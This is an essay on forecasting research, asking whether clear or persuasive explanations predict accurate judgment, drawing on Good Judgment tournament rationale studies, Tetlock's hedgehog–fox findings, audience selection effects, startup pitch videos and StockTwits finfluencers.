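Process accountability lengthened rationales the most and improved accuracy the least, while working in teams lengthened them the least and improved accuracy the most. The simple averages from the fourth year are even less favorable to process accountability. Trained people who worked alone wrote about 46 words per rationale and had an average accuracy score of 0.01. Those the organizers judged purely on process wrote about 62 words and scored 0.00. Among trained teams, those judged purely on process wrote 73 words rather than 54 and scored 0.18 rather than 0.21. These differences in accuracy are too small to show that process accountability did harm, but they suggest that it didn't help much.

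Even after allowing for length, process accountability raised the comparison-class score by 0.02, about as much as training or teamwork did, so the extra words were not all padding. People under process accountability had learned to write somewhat more like accurate forecasters, but their forecasts were not much better.

Despite the random assignment, selection bias may have affected this comparison. The analysis left out anyone who made fewer than ten forecasts in a year or whose rationales were too short, and the conditions may have affected who kept writing.

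Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they looked again at training in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. The effect of training on newcomers' writing was much easier to detect than any effect on their accuracy. The 214 trained newcomers wrote longer rationales than the 199 untrained ones, with more facts and more statistical reasoning, as the course had taught. But the two groups were almost equally accurate, with average scores of −0.12 for the trained and −0.13 for the untrained. Earlier work had found that training improves accuracy, and the trained newcomers did look better in one of the three seasons, though not significantly.

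Citing sources, giving numbers and describing the other side fairly are better evidence of good judgment when writers aren't rewarded for them. Outside tournaments, experienced essayists know that thoughtful readers like these habits. Some write this way because they think this way, and others because their readers expect it.

### What readers notice and miss

All the results so far come from software that scored the texts, so they don't show what a human reader would have concluded. Karvetski and colleagues came closer to testing this in their 2026 study. In the last season of the Good Judgment tournament, forecasters on a separate platform read other people's rationales as "tips" and rated each from 1 to 5 for usefulness, guided by the same ten-item checklist. They saw the reasons but not the accompanying probability. The researchers analyzed 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings.

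A rationale's average rating correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast, which means the better-rated of two rationales came with the better forecast about 52% of the time. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, however, a person's average rating correlated at 0.40 with their accuracy over the season.

Luck explains much of the gap. If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast scores badly even if 10% was a sensible figure. Luck evens out over many forecasts, and so do the quirks of individual raters. Readers can therefore judge a writer's accuracy much better from ten explanations than from one, provided the ten address different questions rather than repeat one argument.

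For comparison, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o check each rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as relying on gut feeling, citing past statistics and expressing extreme confidence. They combined the patterns into one score using a statistical procedure fitted to earlier seasons. On the rationales that people had rated, this score correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.23 and with the accuracy of individual forecasters at 0.50. The correlations for the human ratings were 0.07 and 0.40. The score was clearly better for single forecasts, but its advantage for individual forecasters might be due to chance.

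Across all 55,463 rationales, the model-based score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters, compared with 0.06 and 0.39 for older text programs. The score identified poor forecasters better than it distinguished good ones from excellent ones. A forecaster's accuracy over a season correlated more strongly with their accuracy in the previous season (0.70) than with the score from their rationales (0.55). For single forecasts, the rationale score had a slightly higher correlation with accuracy (0.16) than the forecaster's past accuracy did (0.13).

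Human readers had roughly the right idea about what makes a good rationale. They liked facts and concrete detail, and disliked vagueness and gut feeling. Their main mistake was how much weight they gave each feature. Length, measured as the square root of the word count, correlated at 0.62 with their ratings but at −0.03 with accuracy in the same sample. Readers barely penalized extreme confidence, which was the strongest predictor of a poor forecast when the researchers analyzed all the patterns together. They also disagreed with one another, with any two readers' ratings correlating at only 0.33 on average.

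Readers were better at judging single rationales in a newer experiment than in the older tournament. The experiment involved different people and questions, and it asked for ranges of numbers instead of the probability of an event. Karvetski and colleagues applied their scoring method, without refitting, to 42,809 rationales from this experiment. Readers' ratings of helpfulness correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, slightly above the 0.16 for the model's score. For individual forecasters, the model's score again had the higher correlation, at 0.46 compared with 0.33 for readers' ratings.

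GPT-4o may have known how the events in the older tournament turned out and given higher scores to rationales that reached the right answer. The newer experiment also helps address this concern, because its questions closed in summer 2025, long after the model's training data ended, and the scores still predicted accuracy.

Raters in both experiments judged usefulness or helpfulness, and nobody asked whether they could follow a rationale and restate it. These studies therefore test how people reason on paper more than how clearly they explain. Raters in the older tournament had also forecast the same questions beforehand and had a checklist to guide them, advantages that someone reading an essay about an unfamiliar danger usually lacks. The rationales were short, with a median length of 35 words among those of at least ten words.

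### Reasons that improve other people's forecasts

An explanation might help a reader even if its author is a mediocre forecaster. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, used the same system of tips to find out which rationales helped their readers. Readers rated a tip without knowing who had written it and could then change their own forecast. The researchers later checked whether the change had improved the forecast's accuracy.

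Readers revised their forecasts more often after seeing highly rated tips (a correlation of 0.45), but a tip's rating had almost no correlation with improvement in the forecasts (0.01). How often a tip led readers to revise was also nearly uncorrelated with improvement (0.06).

Some of this weakness comes from the measurement. The researchers recorded only whether each change helped or hurt, and many tips had led to only one change, so even a real relationship would look weak. But this noise doesn't explain all of the weakness. Schwartz and colleagues trained a program to predict improvement from a tip's text, and its predictions correlated with actual improvement at 0.21. That test was fairer than the test of the human ratings because it used 500 tips with more than three changes each, but it does show that the text contained some signs of a helpful tip.

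The length of a tip predicted readers' ratings at 0.59 but improvement in forecasts at only 0.02. A readability formula predicted ratings at 0.23, and adding it to length made no difference. Readers gave high ratings to tips with numbers, parentheses and references to news articles. The tips that improved forecasts had more adverbs, more negative words such as "no" and "unlikely", and more conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas". Those conjunctions often link a point to something that limits it, which fits the finding that accurate forecasters weigh conflicting considerations.

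These results are relevant both to judging the author of a persuasive explanation and to deciding whether to follow it. In this tournament, readers who changed their forecasts after reading a highly rated tip were no more likely to improve them than those who changed them after reading a poorly rated one.

### Predicting replications and judging language models

Scientists make similar forecasts when they judge whether a published finding will replicate, or appear again when someone repeats the study. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) describes an experiment in which five groups of five people with relevant expertise judged 25 claims from the social and behavioral sciences. Following a set procedure, they investigated each claim, discussed it and estimated the probability that it would replicate, and the researchers then combined the estimates.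 This design is useful for learning which reasons experts give, but less useful for measuring how strongly a person's reasoning correlates with accuracy, because there were only 25 participants. With a sample that small, a correlation can easily be off by 0.4 in either direction, which is larger than most of the correlations from the tournaments.

*The Language of Non Replicable Research* reports that the wording of a study also improved predictions of whether it would replicate, even after the researchers accounted for many other facts about the paper and its authors. Readers form an overall impression of a text, so they may miss patterns spread across thousands of words that a program can detect.

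Researchers have begun to ask the same question about forecasts by language models. *WorldReasoner* (2026) scores AI agents separately on the accuracy of their forecasts and on the quality of their reasoning and evidence. Its measures include how many of the key events an agent identified and how precise its sources were. A model can be right for bad reasons, which scoring outcomes alone would not reveal. The paper also compares the reasoning behind right and wrong forecasts, but treats the results for individual models as exploratory, because few questions remained after the researchers excluded those whose answers a model might already have learned.

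### The dispute over the value of rationales

Some forecasters think rationales are more valuable than the probabilities they come with. If someone says only that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, a reader can't check the figure, adapt it to a slightly different question or tell which news should change it. A good rationale lists the facts the forecast depends on, and may include a simple model whose numbers the reader can replace. On this view, tournaments have produced accurate forecasts but little knowledge that others can use.

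Others trust the probabilities more than the written reasons because probabilities can be scored, and because prose can persuade readers without being right. The tournament evidence supports this concern, since readers rewarded length, overlooked overconfidence, and gave high ratings to tips that did not improve their accuracy.

People who value rationales can reasonably reply that tournaments are a poor place to look for good ones. A contest with dozens of questions rewards forecasters who divide their time among them and avoid large mistakes. Someone who spent a week on one question would have much more to say about it, but would probably lose. Karvetski and colleagues add that forecasters may leave out reasoning that is hard to put into words, or write justifications they thought of afterwards. A careful essay might reveal more about a forecaster's judgment than a hurried note, but the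 forecaster would also have more time to polish it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Rationales are most useful as evidence about people when those people have no track record. In a separate test, Karvetski and colleagues used rationales to try to improve a group's combined forecast. Everyone in the test had a record from the season before. The researchers took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the best 10 or 20 according to various measures. Choosing forecasts by the quality of the rationale attached to each one did little to improve the combined forecast, especially when the researchers used the median. Choosing people by the average quality of their rationales over a season produced some of the clearest gains, as did choosing them by past accuracy.

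## Theory, fame and accuracy among political experts

Most people who enter forecasting tournaments are little-known volunteers. Influential writers have more in common with the experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), who explained politics and economics for a living. Tetlock, a psychologist, spent about 20 years scoring their forecasts. The book is the best-known evidence on whether people who know a problem well can forecast its course.

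Tetlock got the idea for his study on a committee that discussed the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He was 30 and by far its most junior member. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), it struck him how often renowned experts flatly contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments. He later recruited 284 experts, who had more than 12 years of experience on average. *The Limits of Expertise* lists some of his questions: whether a coup would oust Mikhail Gorbachev, whether apartheid would end without violence, and whether Canada would fall apart. The experts answered questions inside and outside their specialties.

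### How Tetlock scored the experts

Most questions had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

This format probably explains why accounts of the study disagree about its size. Some give 82,361 forecasts, while *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives about 28,000. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450, so the larger figure apparently counts every probability as a forecast, and the smaller one counts each expert's answer to a question as one forecast. The division leaves a remainder, which suggests that a few questions had a different number of outcomes or that some answers were missing.

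Tetlock scored experts on calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is how well a person's probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't. His benchmark for ignorance was a "chimp" that gives each of three outcomes a probability of 33%. The chimp cannot discriminate, but its calibration is perfect because exactly one of the three outcomes happens. An expert can therefore beat it only by discriminating well enough to make up for any errors in calibration.

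*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports the results on a combined measure, where higher scores are better:

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Recent frequencies in a broad set of cases | −0.045 |
| Recent frequencies in a narrower set of cases | −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs (experts with one big theory) | −0.025 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Foxes (experts with many partial theories) | 0.015 |
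| Bold extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.025 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.07 |

The average expert barely beat random guessing and lost to a rule that cautiously predicted that recent trends would continue. Statistical models that predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

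Forecasts from a formula that mechanically applied past frequencies were also poor. In later tournaments, accurate forecasters tended to mention comparison classes, but they could adjust for what was unusual about each case.

The experts did about as well outside their specialties as inside them. The only real laypeople in the study, psychology students at Berkeley, did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing. Knowledge therefore improves forecasts up to a point and then almost stops helping. Gardner and Tetlock think that point is about the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine.

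This result weakens the premise that people who understand a problem forecast it better, but Tetlock's experts may not have understood their subjects in the relevant sense. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) complains in *Judging Judgment* that Tetlock chose them for how many facts they knew, with little regard for theory or method. Someone who knows a great deal about China may be unable to explain well why governments tighten or loosen their control over people. Bueno de Mesquita builds forecasting models from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and he thinks theory-driven methods have not had an equal chance to be tested. Understanding may help more than the study suggests, but readers would then need a way to distinguish an expert who understands a subject from one who only knows many facts about it.

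### Hedgehogs and foxes

Some experts were consistently better than others, and Tetlock looked for what set them apart. Education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information made no significant difference. Being on the left or the right didn't either, although moderates did somewhat better than extremists. The strongest predictor was thinking style. Tetlock measured it with a questionnaire about how the experts preferred to reason, and named the two ends of the scale hedgehogs and foxes, after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big theory widely. Foxes draw on many partial theories, doubt all of them somewhat, and change their minds more readily. Most people fall between the two.

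Foxes did better than hedgehogs by 0.04 on the combined measure, more than half the gap between the average expert and the statistical models. Collins reports that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, though these figures compare the extremes of each group. Tetlock tested many traits before he settled on the distinction between hedgehogs and foxes, which raises the risk of a chance finding, but the relationship was significant at the 1% level.

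Hedgehogs did worst in three situations:

- They were less accurate inside their own specialties than outside them, whereas foxes were more accurate inside.
- Their long-range forecasts were especially weak. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, suggests that a rigid view of the world goes further wrong the further ahead someone projects it.
- Hedgehogs with extreme political views did far worse than moderate hedgehogs. Among foxes, extremism hardly mattered.

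The first result is the most troubling for anyone who relies on a specialist with a grand theory. A plausible explanation for it is that a specialist knows enough facts to find support for the theory almost anywhere and to explain away the exceptions.

### How one theory produces an overconfident forecast

A single theory makes a problem easy to explain. Sharon Begley's press account of the study uses the example of a theory that countries with several ethnic groups tend to break up. An expert who believes this can explain Canada's future in a few words: Quebec speaks French, most of the country speaks English, and people who share a language want their own state. Every separatist election win and every quarrel over taxes fits this explanation. Readers can remember the idea and apply it to Belgium.

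Reasons that all come from one theory are not independent evidence, because they all fail if the theory is wrong. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs, the experts who rely on one big theory, explained their forecasts by adding one supporting reason after another, and used "moreover" more than "however". Foxes, who draw on many ideas, often qualified their explanations with "but" and "although". A hedgehog's explanation is easier to follow partly because it leaves out considerations that should lower the forecast's probability.

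Hedgehogs also tended to ignore the chance that their theory was wrong, and so did most of the other experts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expert is 70% sure of the theory about ethnic groups. If the theory is right, Canada has a 90% chance of breaking up, and if it is wrong, a 10% chance. The probability should then be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

or 66%. Tetlock found that experts almost always worked out the odds as if their own view of the world were correct. The expert in this example would answer 90%.

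The expert can then keep believing the theory after its forecasts fail. If Canada holds together, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall from 70% to about 21% under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. When events surprised Tetlock's hedgehogs, they made only 19% of the change the theorem required, while foxes made 59%. A typical hedgehog would therefore still be 61% sure of the theory, and a typical fox 41%. LeCompte adds that when their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%. If the expert makes one forecast that comes true and then one that fails, both with these same odds, the two results should cancel out and leave confidence at 70%, but a hedgehog who updates at the average rates ends up at about 83%.

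Hedgehogs made excuses for their wrong forecasts, such as bad luck, bad timing or a predicted outcome that almost happened. They rarely made the same excuses for rivals.

Both optimists and pessimists predicted too much change. In a newspaper article about the project, Tetlock reports that between 1985 and 2005, experts he calls boomsters gave an average probability of 65% to very good outcomes over ten years, such as rapid growth across sub-Saharan Africa, and 15% of these outcomes happened. Doomsters gave an average of 70% to very bad outcomes, such as the disintegration of India, and 12% happened. Someone who always gave those probabilities would have a Brier score of about 0.38 as a boomster or 0.44 as a doomster, both worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

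### What the book found about fame

Press accounts often say the study found that famous experts were less accurate. Begley calls fame the best predictor of a pundit's inaccuracy. Gardner, in *Clear, Confident, And Wrong*, writes that the more famous an expert is, the less accurate he is. The claim comes in large part from Louis Menand's 2005 New Yorker review of the book. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes Menand's statement that better-known experts make less reliable guesses.

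In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock as saying that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked far from the limelight. But a forecaster can be more overconfident than another and still be more accurate. Suppose a famous forecaster gives a 95% chance to events that happen 80% of the time, while an obscure one gives 60% to events that happen 60% of the time. The famous forecaster is overconfident and the obscure one is perfectly calibrated, but the famous one is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.18 compared with 0.24 (lower is better).

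Tetlock's book does report correlations for a related trait, the tendency to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other." Experts who did this more were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The second figure means that if you pick two of these experts at random, the more balanced one will be less prominent about 59% of the time. Neither figure is a correlation between fame and accuracy.

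*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports only a mild negative correlation between fame and accuracy. It was the largest correlation in a group of background traits, none of which produced a statistically significant result. Thinking style had a stronger and statistically significant relationship with inaccuracy, so fame was not the best predictor of it. Tetlock may have encouraged the belief that it was by writing that hedgehogs make more mistakes but get more hits on Google. That remark links fame to inaccuracy through thinking style, and such indirect links are usually weak. For example, if balanced thinking correlated with accuracy at 0.4 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected accuracy to fame, the correlation between fame and accuracy would be only −0.11.

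Later research also suggests that fame does little to predict either good or poor forecasting. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five categories, roughly in order of strength. Past accuracy is the strongest, and expertise, which includes degrees, publications and media appearances, is the weakest. Thinking style ranks just above expertise, and the properties of people's written rationales belong to a stronger category than either.

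Tetlock thinks that journalists find overconfident experts more quotable, and that overconfident experts may be keener to be quoted, so the link between fame and overconfidence doesn't show that attention makes experts overconfident. A reader who learns that a writer is famous should probably keep about the same estimate of the writer's accuracy, but treat the writer's stated probabilities as somewhat too extreme.

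### What experts do well

In the 2017 Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when political experts are 90% confident that something will happen, it does about 70% of the time. But he said they are very good at "posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options."

These are much the same abilities that make someone good at explaining a problem. If Tetlock is right, people can have them and still forecast badly, and a reader can learn from an expert's questions without adopting the expert's probabilities. His remark also partly supports inferring good advice from good explanation, because experts may supply a good list of options even when they cannot say which will work. However, Tetlock scored the experts' forecasts, not their questions or options, so this part of his remark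 is an informed impression.

One of his experiments suggests that imagining futures can even make forecasts worse. He asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then had them judge the probability of many detailed futures, which combined different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of ill feeling. The probabilities of all the possibilities should add up to 1. Collins reports that they did for the simple question, but that those for the detailed futures added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. Each future seemed likely once the experts had pictured it. When they scaled their answers back to a total of 1, the foxes' forecasts were less accurate than before, and no better than the hedgehogs'.

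A persuasive account can also mislead foxes. A writer who describes one path to disaster in great detail may convince open-minded readers that disaster is more likely, even though each added detail makes that exact path less likely. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed stories that didn't fit their theories, which protected them from this error.

### Were the questions fair?

The economist Bryan Caplan admires the book but thinks it underrates experts. In *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he points out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that experts would have found "dumb". Those are the questions on which a field agrees, and experts would have done very well on them. In Caplan's view, the study shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions but does not test their core findings. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007), he added that the answer options helped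 the chimp, because Tetlock had already divided the outcomes into sensible ranges. The chimp could not, for example, predict that an economy would grow by a million percent.

Caplan is right that nobody should use Tetlock's study to equate experts with astrologers. Collins replies that random guessing is the wrong standard anyway, and that experts also lost to simple extrapolation on the same questions with the same options. Caplan's objection doesn't undermine the comparison between hedgehogs and foxes either, because both groups answered hard questions. When a field agrees, readers have less need to decide which expert's judgment to trust. Readers choosing among rival strategists usually face the kind of controversial question that Tetlock asked.

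Collins also partly excuses the experts because they were filling in a survey, probably off the top of their heads, and faced no public embarrassment if they were wrong. An expert whose career depended on one forecast might have done better, but the low stakes don't explain why hedgehogs did worse in the fields they knew best.

John Cochrane, a finance professor, defended hedgehogs, the experts who reason from a few firm principles, in a response to Gardner and Tetlock. He argued that Tetlock had tested the wrong kind of forecast. Economists mostly try to predict what would happen if a government adopted a policy, such as a minimum wage, and he thinks firm principles are the best guide for those predictions. Cochrane's example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would lead to stagnation with rising prices. Friedman correctly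 predicted this from simple theory, ignoring the large computer models of the time.

Cochrane's defense matters here because advice depends on conditional forecasts. *Putting political experts to the test* (2010) confirms that Tetlock did not try to judge how well experts predict the effects of policies. Gardner and Tetlock answered that Cochrane's idea deserves a test but is very hard to test, because governments rarely adopt a policy exactly as its advocate intended, and the advocate can then say that the forecast's conditions were never met. They also doubted the idea because they knew of no evidence that experts predict policy changes any better than they predict economic or military events. Cochrane's case rests on a few famous successes chosen after the fact, so it leaves open whether hedgehogs as a group are better at forecasting the effects of policies.

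Gardner and Tetlock found another defense more plausible. When something very surprising happens, such as a sudden economic collapse, some hedgehogs have usually predicted it, though they also raise many false alarms. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but according to LeCompte, no reasonable amount closed the gap with foxes. Someone who fears a missed disaster far more than a false alarm could still decide that the correct warnings are worth the false ones. That value judgment gives them a reason to listen to a hedgehog's warning without accepting the hedgehog's probability estimate.

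Hedgehogs are also more useful in groups. Their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because optimists and pessimists canceled each other out. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, describe how fund managers seemed to take advantage of this. Tschoegl had forecast the Japanese economy for fund managers while working as a bank economist in Tokyo. In his summary, they consulted four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then averaged the six forecasts and used the spread to judge the risk. The method depends on hearing hedgehogs who disagree, because the errors of a single clear theorist, or of several who share a theory, don't cancel out.

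### Forecasts over 25 years

Some hedgehogs told Tetlock that his questions didn't look far enough ahead. They thought long-term trends were clear even if the timing of events was not. Tetlock replied that hedgehogs believed in conflicting trends, so only a few of them could be right.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied longer-range forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change within 5, 10 or 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts.

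*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, notes that the forecasters classified more than 90% of cases correctly. The researchers chose events that seldom happen, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. If 5% of borders change, someone who always predicts no change is right 95% of the time. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came largely from raising fewer false alarms, which is a real skill when most countries never build a bomb.

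The specialists' advantage also depended on how history happened to turn out. Tetlock and colleagues considered how different events before 2022 would have changed the results. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it. Even 25 years of results can therefore leave some doubt about who had better judgment.

Expertise improves some long-range forecasts. The study's best clue to where it will help is a specialist's advantage in shorter forecasts on the same subject. Nobody can use this clue for a danger so new that no shorter forecasts exist.

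Tetlock returns to the question of theory in *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024). Among the rival schools of international relations, neorealists explain wars and alliances by the lack of any authority above states, while neo-institutionalists emphasize how shared rules and organizations help states cooperate. Tetlock argues that a neorealist's forecasting record is weak evidence of whether neorealism is true, because too many other things affect each outcome. But it is good evidence of how far to believe that person's claims about what a policy will lead to.

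Judging whether an explanation is right is separate from judging whether to take the explainer's advice, though readers of a good explanation tend to merge the two. Someone may accept the neorealist account of why states arm themselves and still want to check a particular neorealist's past forecasts before taking that person's advice on an alliance. The records from *Expert Political Judgment* cannot be used for this check, because Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part.

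## How audiences select the explainers they hear

Tetlock recruited his experts himself, but ordinary readers mostly encounter explainers who already have an audience. This can produce a selection effect, in which clarity and good judgment are negatively correlated among well-known writers even though they are unrelated, or even positively correlated, among everyone who writes on the subject.

### When clarity can stand in for accuracy

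Suppose 400 people write about banking crises. Half explain things clearly, half forecast accurately, and the two qualities are unrelated. Then 100 writers have both qualities, 100 are only clear, 100 are only accurate, and 100 have neither. Readers notice anyone with at least one of the two. They notice clear writers for their good articles, and unclear writers only for accurate forecasts, such as a warning about a bank that later collapses.

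Of the 200 clear writers people have heard of, 100 are accurate. All 100 of the unclear writers people have heard of are accurate, because unclear writers get noticed only for their accuracy. Clarity and accuracy therefore have a correlation of −0.5 among the 300 well-known writers, although the correlation among all 400 writers is zero. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in the 1940s.

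Audience selection does not make clear writers less accurate. A well-known clear writer has an even chance of being accurate, the same as a writer picked at random, and looks bad only in comparison with well-known unclear writers, who are more likely to be accurate.

Each cell in the table gives the share of accurate writers among those whom readers notice. This share depends on the rule for getting noticed and on how closely clarity and accuracy are linked. In the "unrelated" case, half of the clear writers and half of the unclear ones are accurate. In the "linked" case, 80% of the clear writers and 20% of the unclear ones are accurate, a correlation of 0.6.

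| Whom readers notice | Unrelated: clear writers | Unrelated: unclear writers | Linked: clear writers | Linked: unclear writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Anyone clear or accurate | 50% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Only those both clear and accurate | 100% | none noticed | 100% | none noticed |
| 90% of those with both qualities, 50% with one, 10% with neither | 64% | 83% | 88% | 56% |

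If readers notice only people who are both clear and accurate, every well-known writer is accurate, and clarity can't help anyone choose among them. The last row allows for luck, since some good writers stay obscure and some bad ones become famous. Unclear writers are still more likely to be accurate than clear ones when the two qualities are unrelated. Clear writers remain more likely to be accurate when the qualities are strongly linked, but their lead shrinks from 60 points to 32.

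Audience selection doesn't always distort the link between clarity and accuracy. Suppose the two are unrelated and half of all writers are accurate. If being clear triples a writer's chance of being noticed and being accurate doubles it, whether or not the writer has the other quality, then two thirds of well-known writers are accurate, among the clear and the unclear alike. But if either quality can make up for the lack of the other, well-known clear writers are accurate less often than well-known unclear ones.

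If readers can't detect accuracy at all, they choose writers by clarity alone, so well-known writers are as accurate as clear writers in general. In practice, the accuracy of well-known writers depends on what audiences reward. Among Tetlock's political experts, fame and accuracy were only weakly related. Finance offers more detailed evidence, because judgments can be checked against share prices and company failures within a few years.

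### Warm pitches and weaker startups

In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) studied startups that applied to accelerators, programs that invest a small fixed sum in young companies. Five large American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars, required or strongly encouraged applicants to submit a short video about their team and idea. The figures that follow come from Hu and Ma's working paper, which covers 1,139 of these videos from 2010 to 2019, with a median length of 68 seconds.

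Software rated the speakers' facial expressions ten times a second, along with the emotion in their voices and their use of positive, negative, warm and ability-related words. A statistical procedure then combined the ratings into one score for how positive the pitch was. The score depends mostly on how excited and pleasant the voice sounds, and only slightly on smiles and warm words. When people judged which of two videos was more positive, their choice matched the software's rating almost 90% of the time.

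The accelerators funded 8.5% of the applicants. A pitch that was one standard deviation more positive was about three percentage points more likely to win funding, and still 2.6 points more likely after Hu and Ma accounted for the founders' education and experience. In the most positive fifth of pitches, 12.3% won funding, compared with 6.1% in the least positive fifth. Founders who talked more about their own ability did worse.

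Hu and Ma then followed startups that had received early funding by 2017, between 132 and 174 of them depending on the measure. A startup whose pitch was one standard deviation more positive was about nine percentage points less likely to raise more venture capital and four percentage points less likely to have a working website in July 2019. Startups with more positive pitches also had fewer employees.

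Hu and Ma think investors accepted weaker businesses from enthusiastic founders than from flat speakers. They don't conclude that enthusiasm itself harms a company. Their explanation resembles the banking example, in which a writer could become known for either quality. It also suggests that the investors gave enthusiasm too much weight, because otherwise the startups they funded with enthusiastic founders should have done about as well as the others.

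That inference depends on an assumption about how outcomes vary within each group, because Hu and Ma compare averages, while a test for bias should compare the startups that barely got in. They also had too few companies that went public or were acquired to tell whether enthusiastic founders produce more of the rare huge successes that venture investors want.

In a separate experiment, 102 master's students at the Yale School of Management each watched ten pitches, said whether they would invest, and estimated each startup's chance of survival. They earned course credit for good picks and accurate estimates. When a pitch was one standard deviation more positive, students were 12.5 percentage points more likely to invest and estimated the startup's chance of surviving three years, if funded, to be two points higher. Among startups that had actually received funding, a pitch that much more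 positive was associated with a survival rate about 12 points lower.

Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the students' bias to inaccurate beliefs and 18% to a taste for positive pitches. The larger figure mostly reflects how badly the startups did, because it counts the whole gap between what the students expected and what happened. Enthusiasm in a pitch raised their estimates by only two points. Given the study's estimate of how strongly beliefs drove investment, those two points explain about four points of extra investment, compared with seven from taste. The students' main error was failing to recognize enthusiasm as a bad sign, since they treated it as only a slightly good one.

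The score measures warmth and passion, not clarity. Hu and Ma did not test whether viewers could follow a pitch or restate the business idea, and an enthusiastic founder may explain a product badly. Like the experiments with smooth and halting lecturers, the study shows that audiences respond to delivery, and it extends this finding to experienced investors with real money at stake.

### Financial influencers and their followers

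*Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) studies people who give unsolicited investment advice on StockTwits, a social network for discussing shares. The data cover 72 million posts by more than 29,000 users from July 2013 to January 2017.

Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral about a share. For a positive post, the researchers took the share's return over the next 20 trading days and subtracted the return that standard measures of risk would predict. For a negative post, they reversed the sign. Each user's average is roughly what a reader would have gained or lost each month by following that user.

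The median of these averages was −0.37% a month, but the typical standard error was nearly three points, so most users are hard to distinguish from someone who guesses. The researchers therefore estimated the makeup of the whole group. They assumed that it contained people with positive, zero and negative true skill, and that luck had added a random error to each person's average, which tended to be larger for people whose results varied more. They then looked for the mix that best reproduced the averages in the data.

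In Kakhbod and colleagues' March 2023 version, 28% of the users had skill, and their advice beat the market by a risk-adjusted 2.6% a month. Another 16% had no skill. The remaining 56% had negative skill, and their advice trailed the market by 2.3% a month. Ignoring trading costs, a reader would have done better by doing the opposite of what this last group recommended.

These figures have barely changed. The December 2024 version gives 28%, 17% and 55%, and slides that Kakhbod and colleagues presented in January 2025 give 29%, 16% and 55%. In the abstract of the May 2025 version, they omit the percentages but still report that only a minority of users have skill. The Swiss Finance Institute repeated the 28% figure in *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026).

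The average loss combines two quite different groups. In the December 2024 estimates, about 45% of all users had mildly negative skill, averaging −1.2% a month, while another 9% averaged −9.2%. The method also provides much more information about the group than about any one member. Fewer than 3% of users were unambiguously skilled.

Skilled users had fewer followers than the rest, based on follower counts from February 2018, about a year after the last posts in the data. Users who posted more had more followers and were less likely to be skilled. Skilled users tended to go against recent price movements and the prevailing mood on the site, while those with negative skill recommended shares that had already risen. Followers could have used these habits to choose better advisers, but mostly didn't.

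The outcome was worse on StockTwits than in the banking example, where well-known clear writers were at least as accurate as writers in general. StockTwits audiences favored frequent posters, who tended to give poor advice, so the people they followed gave worse advice than the people they ignored. Kakhbod and colleagues offer a model of how this can last. In the model, people choose whom to follow partly by visibility, visibility grows with the number of followers, and people are slow to learn who is skilled. A poor adviser who starts with more followers than a better one can therefore keep increasing that lead.

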